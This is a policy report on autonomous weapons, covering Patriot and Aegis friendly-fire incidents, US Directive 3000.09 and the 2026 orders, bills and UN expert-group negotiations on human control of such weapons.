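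The army had reason to fear holding fire as well as firing, because Patriot's worst failure in that war had been a miss. A Scud hit a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers. The cause was a timing error in the software that grew worse the longer the computer ran. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, reports that specialists already knew about the error and had written a correction, but did not rush to release it because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it.

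### The Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a Patriot missile hit a British Tornado that was returning from a mission over Iraq and had just begun its descent towards its base in Kuwait. The missile killed the pilot and the navigator.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. The system queried the object by IFF (identification friend or foe) and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, as their self-defence rules allowed.

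The inquiry found a string of causes:

- **The target profile was too broad.** Programmers had based it on the many anti-radiation missiles that exist around the world, and a descending Tornado fitted it. The inquiry thought they should have based it on the missiles that Iraq was known to have.
- **The friend-or-foe check failed on both sides.** The Tornado's equipment had a fault, probably a loss of power that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The battery could send the encrypted query, but nobody had loaded the codes for a simpler one that all coalition aircraft used.
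- **The crew were nearly cut off.** Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture.
- **The crew had learned to be quick.** Their training taught them to engage early and trust the system, and spent little time on false alarms.

The inquiry also criticised the rules of engagement and the aircraft's assigned route, which took no account of where the Patriots were. Ivor Caplin, the defence minister who presented the findings to Parliament, said that no single cause was to blame (Caplin, 2004). The American investigation likewise found no negligence and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

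Accounts differ on whether a person or the computer fired. Breaking Defense reported that Patriot batteries were in automatic mode at the time. According to the British summary, the crew launched the missile, and Kahn and colleagues write that an operator confirmed the shot in some of the 2003 incidents. The difference may not matter much, because either way people present could have prevented the firing, but they had one minute and almost no independent way to check the label on the screen.

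The inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. This is a reason to delay firing, which a machine can do as well as a person. But if the object had been an anti-radiation missile, waiting could have killed the crew. A narrower profile or a working IFF set would have saved the Tornado without that risk.

### The F/A-18

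Two days later a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook it for an enemy battery and fired a missile at it, but no one was hurt.

By then commanders wanted a second look before any launch. Hawley explains that they left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody made them ready. In early April the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. *Machine Failing* traces such "ghost tracks" to interference between Patriot radars that stood close together and followed the same aircraft. The officer directing the batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, intending them only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired.

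The interceptor flew to where the missile was expected to be, switched on its own seeker, found a United States Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

According to a Washington Post report reproduced by the AI Incident Database, operators at two batteries and a command centre had all taken the jet for an Iraqi missile. If the radars were interfering with one another, the batteries could share the same false track, so their agreement confirmed very little. The commanders' safeguard, a person between the computer and the launch, was weak for a different reason. Switching to "ready" also meant "fire", and under pressure the officer either forgot this or did not know it. An army board recommended a reprimand because he had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, since the board was judging with hindsight.

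### Too much trust

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported that in 30 days Patriot units engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. Patriots shot down two of those aircraft, about one for every 20,000 sorties. But by Hawley's count, American batteries engaged only 11 targets in all, so 18% of their targets were friendly. This is the base-rate problem from the vehicle example, with a far lower base rate.

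The board named three shortfalls. The encrypted IFF system had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Air-defence systems did not share what they detected, so a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot also operated largely automatically, and its operators had learned to trust it, which suited a heavy missile attack but not the war it was in. The board recommended giving operators more control.

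It also called Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. At least eight of the nine engagements had worked, and no missile had caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. After the F/A-18 was shot down, the air force took away the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence. But Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often leaves too little time to ask for permission, and that it was lucky that no more came.

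Hawley's team at the Army Research Laboratory spent much of 2004 studying the shootings. In *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), he identifies two problems. Engineers had automated every function they could and left the operators to watch and override, a job that people do badly. The general who asked for the study described the crews' working day as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The crews had also shown "unwarranted and uncritical trust in automation". Hawley doesn't blame them much for this, because they had done what their training and their commanders encouraged.

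His diagnosis is credible partly because he had made it 11 years in advance. Because his warnings had gone unheeded, he may have been inclined to see them confirmed, but the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board independently found that crews had learned to trust the system. That trust explains why nobody caught the errors but doesn't explain why they arose. The British inquiry concluded that a single correct IFF reply would have prevented the attack on the Tornado, however much the crew trusted the system.

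There is less agreement on whether such accidents can be avoided. Hawley considers them "normal accidents", meaning that some combination of faults will eventually cause them in any system this complex. *Machine Failing* accepts this for the ghost tracks, which were hard to foresee, but not for the other faults. Operators and pilots had known about the identification faults for years, and some pilots were afraid to fly near Patriots. The study blames a development process in which soldiers tested the system only after its design was too advanced to change. The Tornado case suggests the study is right, since most of what went wrong that night was already known or easy to check.

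The army later added a setting called Weapon Safe, which requires an operator to consent to each engagement. It also taught crews how to question the computer's labels. Hawley welcomed both changes, but in 2017 he reported that crews in tests still made similar mistakes when events departed from the script. He argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated. He would keep the automatic mode for mass missile attacks, which would overwhelm any crew that had to approve each shot.

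### The Vincennes

People made the decision to fire in the worst accident involving any of these systems. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian boats around the Strait of Hormuz when an Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield used by both airliners and military aircraft. The ship's captain, Will Rogers, decided to fire about four minutes after the plane appeared on the radar. Two missiles destroyed the plane, Iran Air Flight 655, and killed all 290 people on board.

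The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew* reported that the official investigation found the crew had misread the Aegis data. The aircraft was climbing slowly in a civilian air corridor, but the crew believed it was descending towards them at a fighter's speed. They were under great stress, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American warship, the Stark, the year before. Many people have concluded that the mistake was the crew's rather than the machine's.

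The data were largely correct, but the way the system presented them contributed to the error. Aegis gives each radar contact a number, and the airliner's was 4474. A nearby American frigate, the Sides, had given the same aircraft a different number. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* reports that the computer matched the two records, kept the number from the Sides and reassigned 4474 to an American navy jet far away. When Rogers asked what 4474 was doing, he was told it was descending, which was true of the jet, not the airliner.

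*Machine Failing* treats this reconstruction as possible but not certain, and adds that the display gave an aircraft's altitude without showing whether it was rising or falling. Operators had to compare readings from different moments, in their heads or on paper, during a battle. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the company that built Aegis who had served on warships in Vietnam, had argued fiercely but unsuccessfully for an indicator in the 1970s. After the investigation the Pentagon promised to modify the displays and disciplined nobody, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

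According to the Naval History and Heritage Command, the captain of the Sides, David Carlson, correctly concluded from the aircraft's steady climb and the absence of a fighter's radar emissions that it was an airliner. This human check saved nobody, because Carlson assumed that the Vincennes, with its more advanced radar, had a better picture than he did, and he kept his conclusion to himself.

We can't conclude that Aegis would have spared the airliner if it had been in charge, because that would have depended on the conditions the crew had set. If those conditions had taken account of the climb and the air corridor, the computer might have held fire. But the aircraft was approaching the ship and had not answered its radio warnings. Under a 1991 navy training manual quoted by Kahn and colleagues, crews were to assume that a contact was an enemy if time was short and they could not get the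 correct IFF response. A computer following that rule might well have fired too, depending on which replies it accepted as correct. Patriot's computer worked on a similar principle in 2003, when it treated the Tornado's silence as evidence that the plane was a missile.

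## What has United States policy required since 2012?

In November 2012 Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued Directive 3000.09, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, a short guide for members of Congress. The directive set general terms for weapons such as Phalanx and Patriot, and for the more capable ones the Department of Defense expected to follow. In January 2023 the department replaced it with the version that gives the current definitions of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

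The directive bans no class of autonomous weapon, but it requires top officials to approve some weapons in advance. A supervised gun that shoots down missiles can go through ordinary procurement, while a weapon that searches for targets needs senior review. This division largely follows the unwritten rule of earlier decades.

### Who must approve what

Mines, unguided bombs, munitions that an operator steers by hand, unarmed craft and cyber weapons fall outside the directive. A new version of CAPTOR might therefore escape it if the navy classed it as a mine, even though it would pick its own submarine to attack. For other weapons, officials have to answer four questions:

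1. Does any of the weapon's intended modes let it select its own targets? If not, it is semi-autonomous and needs no senior review.
2. Does it only defend, firing at objects and not at people, with an operator supervising? If so, it is exempt when it intercepts sudden or massed attacks on a base with people in it or a crewed craft. It is also exempt when it protects uncrewed vehicles on operations.
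3. Does it use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment? If so, it is exempt.
4. Have senior officials already approved it, or a version close enough to it? If so, that approval still holds.

A weapon that is not exempt on any of these grounds needs approval twice. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve it. Before fielding, it needs approval from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment and the vice chairman. Formal development starts only after a preliminary design review, so engineers can do a good deal of work on a weapon before any of these officials has to consider it.

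Exempt weapons still need realistic testing and a legal review, and the Pentagon expects a written record of why each one is exempt. But a new Patriot would not need senior review as long as a crew supervised it, because it defends bases against fast missiles. The exemption does not depend on how many friendly aircraft are flying in the area, even though their number made Patriot's automatic mode so dangerous in 2003.

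### Taking one drone through the steps

Suppose the army buys a loitering munition, a kind of attack drone, to destroy rocket launchers. An operator watches its video, picks out a launcher and orders the attack, and the drone steers itself to the target. This version is semi-autonomous. The army records that the drone needs no senior review, tests it, has lawyers check it and puts it into service.

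Then the enemy starts jamming the video link, so the army wants software that lets the same drone search a square ten kilometres on each side for half an hour and attack any launcher that scores above a set threshold. Because the drone would now select its own targets, the army must ask for senior review. Having an operator monitor the drone would not make it exempt, because it hunts launchers rather than intercepting attacks.

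Before development begins, the three officials look mainly at the drone's design. They verify that commanders can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the drone, that it will stay within the time and area the commanders intend, and that the way it selects targets accounts for the risk to everything else in the square. They also check its protection against failures and hacking, the plans for testing it and for following the Pentagon's ethical principles on AI, and a preliminary legal review.

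Before fielding the drone, the army must show results from tests that resemble real operations, including an enemy who tries to fool it, perhaps by disguising lorries as launchers. Engineers must have shown that they can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. Operators must be trained, and their controls must make clear what the drone is doing and how to switch it off. The army also needs a way to notice when conditions in the field start to differ from those in the tests. Lawyers must complete a full review.

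None of these requirements is numerical. Testing must provide "sufficient confidence", and its standard should reflect how bad a mistaken strike would be. The directive also allows for some mistakes, since it requires their risk to fall to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". This resembles the threshold formula without values for *B* and *C*. If tests showed that one in twenty of the drone's matches was a civilian lorry, officials could either approve or reject the drone without breaking the directive.

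Any approval applies to particular conditions. If officials approve the drone for a desert front with hardly any civilian traffic, the army needs a new review to use it over a town when the setting differs "substantially" from the approved one. The same applies to new algorithms, missions, kinds of target or expected enemy countermeasures. This rule suits the base-rate problem well, since the town has far more civilian traffic. The word "substantially" is its weak point, because retraining the recognition software on new images might or might not count. Officials have to decide case by case, and a working group advises them when they ask.

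### Waivers

If the army cannot wait, any of the three under secretaries or the vice chairman may ask the deputy secretary of defense for a waiver on grounds of "urgent military need". A waiver removes the senior review and the checks that go with it, and the directive sets no limit on how long the waiver lasts. Separate requirements to test the drone and review its legality still apply, but the army itself would do much of that work.

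Section 1061 of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* requires the defense secretary to notify the congressional defense committees in writing within 30 days of any waiver. The notice must explain the reason for the waiver, describe the weapon and say how long the waiver is expected to last. It must be unclassified but may include a classified annex.

Because the notice can come a month after the waiver, the committees can object to a weapon but may be too late to stop its first use. The duty to notify them also applies under any directive that replaces the current one. It would have little effect, though, if a replacement dropped the senior review, because the Pentagon would have no review to waive.

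### What changed between 2012 and 2023

In *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, the Pentagon's announcement of the new version, Garamone (2023) wrote that the "core of the directive remains unchanged" and gave three reasons for the update: new technology, a reorganised department and a changed security environment. Most of the edits are modest, but a few changed which weapons are exempt from review.

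| Subject | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| The person in charge of the weapon | "Human operator" | "Operator", which the glossary defines as a person |
| Exempt defensive weapons | Supervised, never aimed at people, defending crewed bases and craft | Supervised, aimed only at materiel, defending bases and craft with people in them, sometimes from a distance over a network |
| Defence of uncrewed vehicles | Needed senior review | Exempt if supervised and aimed only at materiel |
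| Loss of radio contact | An uncrewed craft's semi-autonomous weapons must not pick new targets | No separate clause |
| Limits on each engagement | Time | Time and area |
| Artificial intelligence | No separate rules | Five ethical principles and extra testing |
| Waivers | Could not remove the legal review | Can remove the whole senior review, including its legal check |

The five principles require the Pentagon's AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The most useful of them for a weapon is probably "governable", which means people can switch off a system that shows unintended behaviour.

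Dropping the clause on lost radio contact had a limited effect. A drone that picks a new target when the link fails is autonomous by definition, so it still needs senior review unless it is exempt on other grounds. The waiver change also had a limited effect, because another paragraph still requires a legal review of every weapon the services buy.

The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles matters more. The older exemption is justified by the need to protect a crew, whose lives make *B* very large and warrant firing at a fairly low certainty. If a supervised gun protects an unmanned boat, *B* is little more than the price of the boat. The gun could still fire on a fishing vessel with a family aboard, because "materiel" rules out people as targets but not the things they travel in. By the threshold formula, the gun on the unmanned boat should need much greater certainty than a Phalanx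 on a destroyer, yet both are exempt from senior review. The new exemption also doesn't require the attack to be sudden or massed.

### No rule that a person must approve each shot

Many people believe that American policy requires a human in the loop. A Pentagon official encouraged this belief in June 2026, in a statement quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The official said the directive maintains that the armed forces have always kept a human operator "in the loop" when using autonomous capabilities.

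The directive contains no such rule. It defines autonomous weapons as ones that attack without further intervention by an operator, and sets out how the Pentagon may approve them. The official's claim is also a poor description of practice, since a Phalanx in automatic mode fires without an operator's approval. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 update as a Pentagon official and had co-written the 2015 survey of earlier autonomous weapons, tried to correct the misunderstanding in a May 2025 article.

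The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". An American paper for the 2018 Geneva talks explained that people must be involved in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but need not control it manually. For the launcher-hunting drone, a person could exercise that judgment by choosing the square, the half hour, the target type and the threshold, and then deciding to launch.

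Human Rights Watch considers this standard too weak and wants a treaty that requires meaningful human control. In its 2023 review of the directive, it also noted that the policy applies only to the Defense Department, so it does not cover the CIA. This gap matters more than the dropped word "human", because the CIA has also carried out drone strikes.

Human Rights Watch is right that the standard's word "appropriate" leaves the Pentagon to judge its own conduct. But requiring a person to approve every shot would stop ships from defending themselves against a volley of missiles, so any workable standard has to vary with the weapon and the place. A flexible standard restrains the Pentagon only if outsiders can see how the Pentagon applies it, and so far they have seen very little.

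### Has any weapon gone through the review?

In September 2023 a Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the review "with regard to any particular weapon system", and said only that officials are always assessing which reviews a possible new weapon would need. Two months later Bajak (2023) suggested that Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap drones, might speed up decisions on lethal autonomy.

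Congress may know more, because the defence act for fiscal 2025 required reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The 2026 act required those reports to cover legal reviews as well.

The silence has several possible explanations. Officials may have approved weapons in secret, or turned some down. They may also have had almost nothing to review, because the procedure gives programme managers a reason to avoid it. If the army keeps one operator's click in the launcher-hunting drone's attack sequence, the drone stays semi-autonomous and needs none of the six signatures. That click is a much weaker safeguard if the operator approves every proposed target than if the operator has a clear picture and time to study it. The directive requires controls that help operators make informed decisions, but outside the senior review no top Pentagon official has to confirm that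 the controls do so.

### The orders of 2026

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to adopt a policy requiring its AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The article added that the order implied the department would reconsider its earlier restraints.

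The order did not change the directive, but it targeted a separate set of limits, the conditions that companies write into their contracts. The AI company Anthropic refused to give up its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons, which led to a long dispute. American law has no general ban on such weapons, so without contract limits the main obstacle to a lawful but unwise use is the Pentagon's own policy, which it can change at any time.

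Five months later, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed by President Trump on 5 June, gave the defense secretary 90 days to issue an updated Directive 3000.09 and ordered yearly reviews of it. (The memorandum calls him the "Secretary of War", from a second name the administration gave the department in 2025.) It also strengthened the January order by requiring agencies to make sure that no company can disable, degrade or secretly alter an AI system that troops depend on. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the new policy, with exceptions of up to a year.

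The memorandum gives little indication of what the new directive should contain. It requires agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and an official could easily count the senior review as one. Agencies must also ensure that AI systems are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The memorandum defines controllability as being able to monitor a system and its results and to take corrective action. A weapon might meet that definition even if its operators could correct it only after it had fired in error. The memorandum keeps commanders accountable, but it does not mention the standard of appropriate human judgment.

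The 90-day deadline passed on 3 September. The last public version of the directive still appears to be the one from January 2023, so nobody outside the government can say what any rewrite changes. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have finished a new version and not published it. The memorandum also called for a classified annex, so part of the new policy could stay secret even if a new directive is published.

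Before the deadline, senators disagreed about how much the rewrite mattered. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, feared the Pentagon would move too fast, and told NOTUS that taking people out of the decision to kill makes it easier to go to war. Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, thought any policy might be out of date within six months and had to account for what adversaries were building.

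Horowitz was less worried than Gallego because he trusted the armed forces to want reliable weapons. His point is fair for weapons that might fail in battle or hit their own side, but the army kept Patriot in service for years with identification faults that its operators and pilots knew about. An army can also be content with a weapon that destroys most launchers even if it hits some lorries. Horowitz himself saw a role for Congress in making human judgment a legal requirement.

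### What Congress might put into law

On 8 June two senior Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, introduced the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026) in the U.S. Senate. The bill would write much of the directive into law, but it begins by setting a Pentagon policy to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI as far as practicable.

In some ways the bill is stricter than the directive. Review of a weapon such as the launcher-hunting drone would start earlier, before prototyping. Each approval would expire after three years, which makes sense because the software changes quickly and enemies adapt to it. The bill would also cover AI that does not itself fire weapons, such as programs that help analysts find targets.

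It is looser in other ways. A single official, the under secretary for research and engineering, would carry out the review, consulting the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs before fielding. The under secretary for policy would lose the power to block a weapon. The exemption for supervised defence against sudden attacks would no longer be limited to protecting bases and crewed craft.

Another exemption in the bill covers weapons that nobody watches continuously. The defense secretary could use such a weapon after a review if it had proved safer and more reliable for the task than supervised alternatives, and if no congressional defense committee objected within 30 days. The exemption treats human supervision as a means to safety that a machine could in principle outdo, and it requires the Pentagon to show that the weapon does so. The law on waivers gives Congress no such chance to object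 beforehand.

The bill would ban autonomous weapons from using lethal force without appropriate human judgment. It defines "appropriate levels of human judgment" only by the danger a weapon would pose to people if it failed. Level 1 weapons would pose little or no danger, and Level 2 weapons moderate to high danger. The bill does not specify what a person must know, decide or be able to stop at either level, so the phrase on which the ban depends would remain nearly as vague as before.

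The Senate Armed Services Committee went further in its draft of the annual defence bill, which it finished on 10 June. The draft largely follows the Coons-Reed bill, with the support of the committee's Republican majority, and includes parts of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly. Kelly wanted to ensure that people keep authority over lethal force, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026).

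According to the Arms Control Association, the committee would require that operators be able to supervise each system, intervene in or end an attack, and take manual control if something fails. Operators would also have to receive enough data to monitor the system, and the system would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. These conditions cover human judgment in far more detail than the directive does. They would also be hard to meet for a weapon like the launcher-hunting drone, which is meant to keep working when the enemy has cut its link to operators.

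The committee also wants a register of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The history of Patriot is a good argument for one, because the army did not act in time on the early warnings. A register would not have forced the army to act, but it would have made the pattern harder to overlook.

Testing could be the weakest part of the plan. The committee would make the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation responsible for showing that weapons work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, but the administration's budget request for the same year would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

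A separate provision would forbid using AI or autonomy to decide whether to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would not stop AI from helping to choose nuclear targets, a use that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed to ban. Wilbanks and Chappell (2026) reviewed the Senate's proposals in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* and concluded that important gaps remained in the protection of civilians.

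### A command for autonomous weapons

The same committee draft proposed a new command for robotic and autonomous systems. According to *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command* (Novelly, 2026), a four-star officer would lead the command, which would handle training, doctrine and the use of the weapons in operations.

Hegseth announced his own version, the Autonomous Warfare Command, in a speech at Quantico on 30 September. It would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*), and each service would set up a component of it (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

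Under a memo of 30 November, the Pentagon plans to send the president its choice of commander for the Autonomous Warfare Command by 7 January 2027 and to have the command partly working by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The command is to work with industry to "rapidly build and sustain" cheap uncrewed forces. The milestones Vincent describes include career paths for robotics specialists and talks with Congress about the command's powers, but no change to how weapons are approved.

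Under the 2023 directive, combatant commanders may not use or modify an exempt weapon in a way that takes it outside the exemption unless senior officials approve. The new command would also have to obey this rule. But Hegseth wants to give it "service-like authorities", so the organisation that uses the weapons in war could also have a large say in developing and buying them. This could help, because users in the field are often the first to learn that a weapon confuses lorries with launchers. But it would also mean that the officers under the most pressure to field drones quickly would be in charge of much of the work that the senior review is supposed to check.

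Creating a combatant command with such powers requires legislation, although according to the memo the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities" if Congress does not act. The obvious place for that legislation is the defense bill for fiscal 2027. *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* (Smith, 2026) described the version that the House Armed Services Committee released on 8 December 2026 as final. But Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that the House and the Senate had each released a version that day and had not settled all their differences.

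The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes sections on the autonomy of uncrewed ships and on standards for networked autonomous weapons used against small drones. The Senate committee's broader rules on human judgment, testing and incidents will bind the Pentagon only if both chambers pass them and the president signs the bill.

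## What have other governments and the United Nations agreed?

Governments have agreed on a working description of autonomous weapons and on a list of ways to keep them under human control, but not on any new binding rule. Most of the talks have taken place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. The parties can add protocols, each on one kind of weapon, and they already have five, including one on blinding lasers. They decide by consensus, so any of them can block a proposal.

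### From informal meetings to a draft text

The parties first discussed autonomous weapons at an informal meeting in 2014. Two years later they set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). By 2019 the group had drawn up eleven guiding principles. Under these, the laws of war apply fully to such weapons, people remain responsible for decisions to use them, and states should check that new weapons are legal. Other principles cover hacking, theft by terrorists and peaceful uses of the technology. Under another, governments should not treat the machines as if they were people.

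The principles don't limit what a machine may attack, where or for how long, and they don't address how certain an identification must be. States that wanted very different things could therefore accept them easily. Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS' work* reports that, at one stage, the group was considering options ranging from a treaty to no new law at all, including a political declaration and a non-binding collection of existing law and good practice.

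In November 2023 the parties gave the experts a more definite task, which was to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to a CCW conference paper (2025). The experts could therefore draft the contents of a treaty before states had agreed to adopt one. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, combined the states' proposals into a "rolling text" and kept revising it. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) reports that delegations still disagreed sharply about the text in March 2026. The chair described the process to a preparatory meeting in September 2026, and his remarks are transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. By then the experts had met formally for 30 days over three years.

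### What the draft would allow and forbid

The June 2026 version, which Sari quotes, covers weapons and linked components that together can "identify, select, and engage a target" without the operator intervening.

The previous version, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), had made clear that a weapon counts even if an operator has set the parameters of its targets, so the description covers the Harpy. A weapon also counts even if it destroys only equipment and kills nobody.

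The December 2025 text also contains the control measures. The right-hand columns below apply them to weapons from earlier sections.

| Draft provision | Would allow | Would forbid or discourage |
|---|---|---|
| A ban on using weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires | A Phalanx on a warship at sea | A drone that searches a crowded town when nobody can foresee what it will hit |
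| Limits on the types of target, duration, area and number of attacks | A drone that hunts rocket launchers in one desert square for half an hour | The same drone with no time limit or boundary |
| No significant change to the mission by the machine itself | Software that adjusts its course in flight | Software that adds a new type of vehicle to its targets |
| A way to switch the weapon off in time, or a mechanism that destroys or disables it | A loitering munition that destroys itself after its search | A CAPTOR mine that stays active indefinitely |
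| A defined perimeter, and use only against "military objects" | Attacks on radars and tanks | A sentry gun that fires at people, if "objects" excludes them |

Only the provision in the top row is a ban. The others describe what states "should" do to ensure "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The text also bans attacks on civilians and the use of weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war, but both were already illegal.

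Under the draft, states should test weapons in realistic conditions, train the people who use them, and reduce automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The draft sets no confidence threshold or maximum false-positive rate. Two states could both follow it even if one required a 99% chance that a vehicle was a launcher and the other required 60%.

### The Red Cross proposal

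In May 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposed stricter rules. It would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons, meaning those whose users cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain what they will do. This ban would probably cover a weapon that kept learning after launch and so changed what it treated as a target. The ICRC would also ban autonomous weapons aimed at people, partly on moral grounds.

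Other autonomous weapons would remain legal, but they could attack only objects that are military by nature, and only for a short time, in a small area and away from civilians. People would have to supervise them and be able to step in and switch them off.

These rules would permit the Phalanx at sea and the launcher-hunting drone in an empty desert. They would forbid using the same drone over a town, however good its software, or against a lorry carrying ammunition. A pilot may lawfully bomb that lorry, but lorries are not military by nature, and a machine searching for them would find mostly civilian ones.

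The ICRC's limits work mainly by keeping the weapon away from civilian traffic, which raises the base rate of military targets, rather than by requiring a better score. Outsiders could also check compliance more easily, since they can often find out where a weapon was used but not what threshold its users had set. But the rule would exclude a machine from populated areas even if it had proved more accurate there than soldiers.

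The rolling text included only part of this approach. Before the experts' last session, the ICRC (2026) asked for a ban on systems that target people directly and for targets to be limited to military objectives by nature. It evidently did not think that the draft's phrase "military objects" already achieved this.

### How a definition can make a ban cheap

Which weapons a state must give up under a ban depends on how the ban defines them. China's 2018 definition required a weapon to have five features at once, one of which was that nobody could switch it off, so any weapon with an off switch would fall outside the ban. China could support the ban and keep every drone and ship's gun it had or planned. A ban that used the Geneva draft's description instead would have covered the Phalanx, the Harpy and the launcher-hunting drone.

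A ban can be useful even when states give up little by accepting it. The CCW parties banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before armies relied on them, and the ban removed an option that some might later have wanted. But few commanders would want a weapon they could not switch off. In a 2022 working paper, China still defined "unacceptable" autonomous weapons by much the same features and treated those that people can suspend at any time as acceptable.

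Russia's papers for the talks have defined these weapons as unmanned systems "other than ordnance" that carry out missions without an operator's involvement. Read literally, this definition excludes munitions, and perhaps loitering munitions like the Harpy. At the September meeting recorded by the United Nations, Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions and argued that autonomous weapons could reduce harm. It accepted that human control is important but wanted each state to decide what form it takes, which means that agreeing to "human control" would commit a state to very little.

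The United Kingdom has abandoned the demanding definition it used in 2011. Since 2022 it has opposed weapons that operate without meaningful human involvement suited to the context, but it has not backed a treaty to enforce this. Israel, where the Harpy is made, has long argued that existing law is enough and that autonomy can help armed forces obey it.

Many of the states that want a treaty favour a broad definition with two levels of rules, one prohibiting some weapons and the other regulating the rest. With this approach, a Phalanx would count as an autonomous weapon but stay in service under rules about where and how crews may use it. Stop Killer Robots (2025), a coalition of campaign groups, also urged the experts to keep the description broad.

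### What the experts agreed in September 2026

The last session of the expert group began on 31 August. On its fourth day, in den Bosch presented a shorter draft that omitted a paragraph on making, acquiring or transferring weapons that cannot be used lawfully. The transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records his explanation that some delegations rejected the word "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, but "should" might have weakened duties that states already had. Austria and Brazil regretted the omission. Switzerland called the remaining text a minimum and warned against cutting any more.

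American and Russian diplomats made more cuts on the final day, when they spent nearly 15 hours revising the document behind closed doors, according to a Washington Post investigation summarised in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). They removed a requirement that the weapons operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" manner, although President Trump's memorandum in June had told American agencies to ensure that their AI was reliable. They also removed a provision on ethics and one that would have had humans review military targets identified by AI before an attack.

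The last of these cuts may have removed only a weak safeguard. The December draft asked for a human assessment of legal obligations, "in particular with regard to" the effects of the machine's choices. It did not require a person to approve each target, and a commander might have made the assessment before launch. A later draft may have strengthened this wording before the diplomats cut it.

The experts adopted their report by consensus, officially on Friday 4 September, the last scheduled day. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) dated the agreement to Saturday. The chair had proposed to "stop the clock" so that the talks could run late.

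The report's description of the weapons is probably its most useful part. In den Bosch put the group's understanding of it on record in another United Nations transcript. The description depends on what a system "is capable of", not on its designers' purpose or its main function. A drone that could attack without approval would seem to count even if its operator currently approves every shot. Under the American directive, such a drone can remain semi-autonomous if one click is required. Like the directive, the description excludes attacks on a "specific group of targets" that people have selected themselves, but not attacks on a whole class of target.

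The United States praised the description and the paragraphs on human judgment. Although states agreed on the wording, they did not agree on its force. Turkey said before the adoption that the text created no new obligations, did not require constant human control, and should not become a step towards a binding treaty. Austria complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute. France listed subjects that still needed work, including reviews of modified weapons and limits on a system's power to change its own mission.

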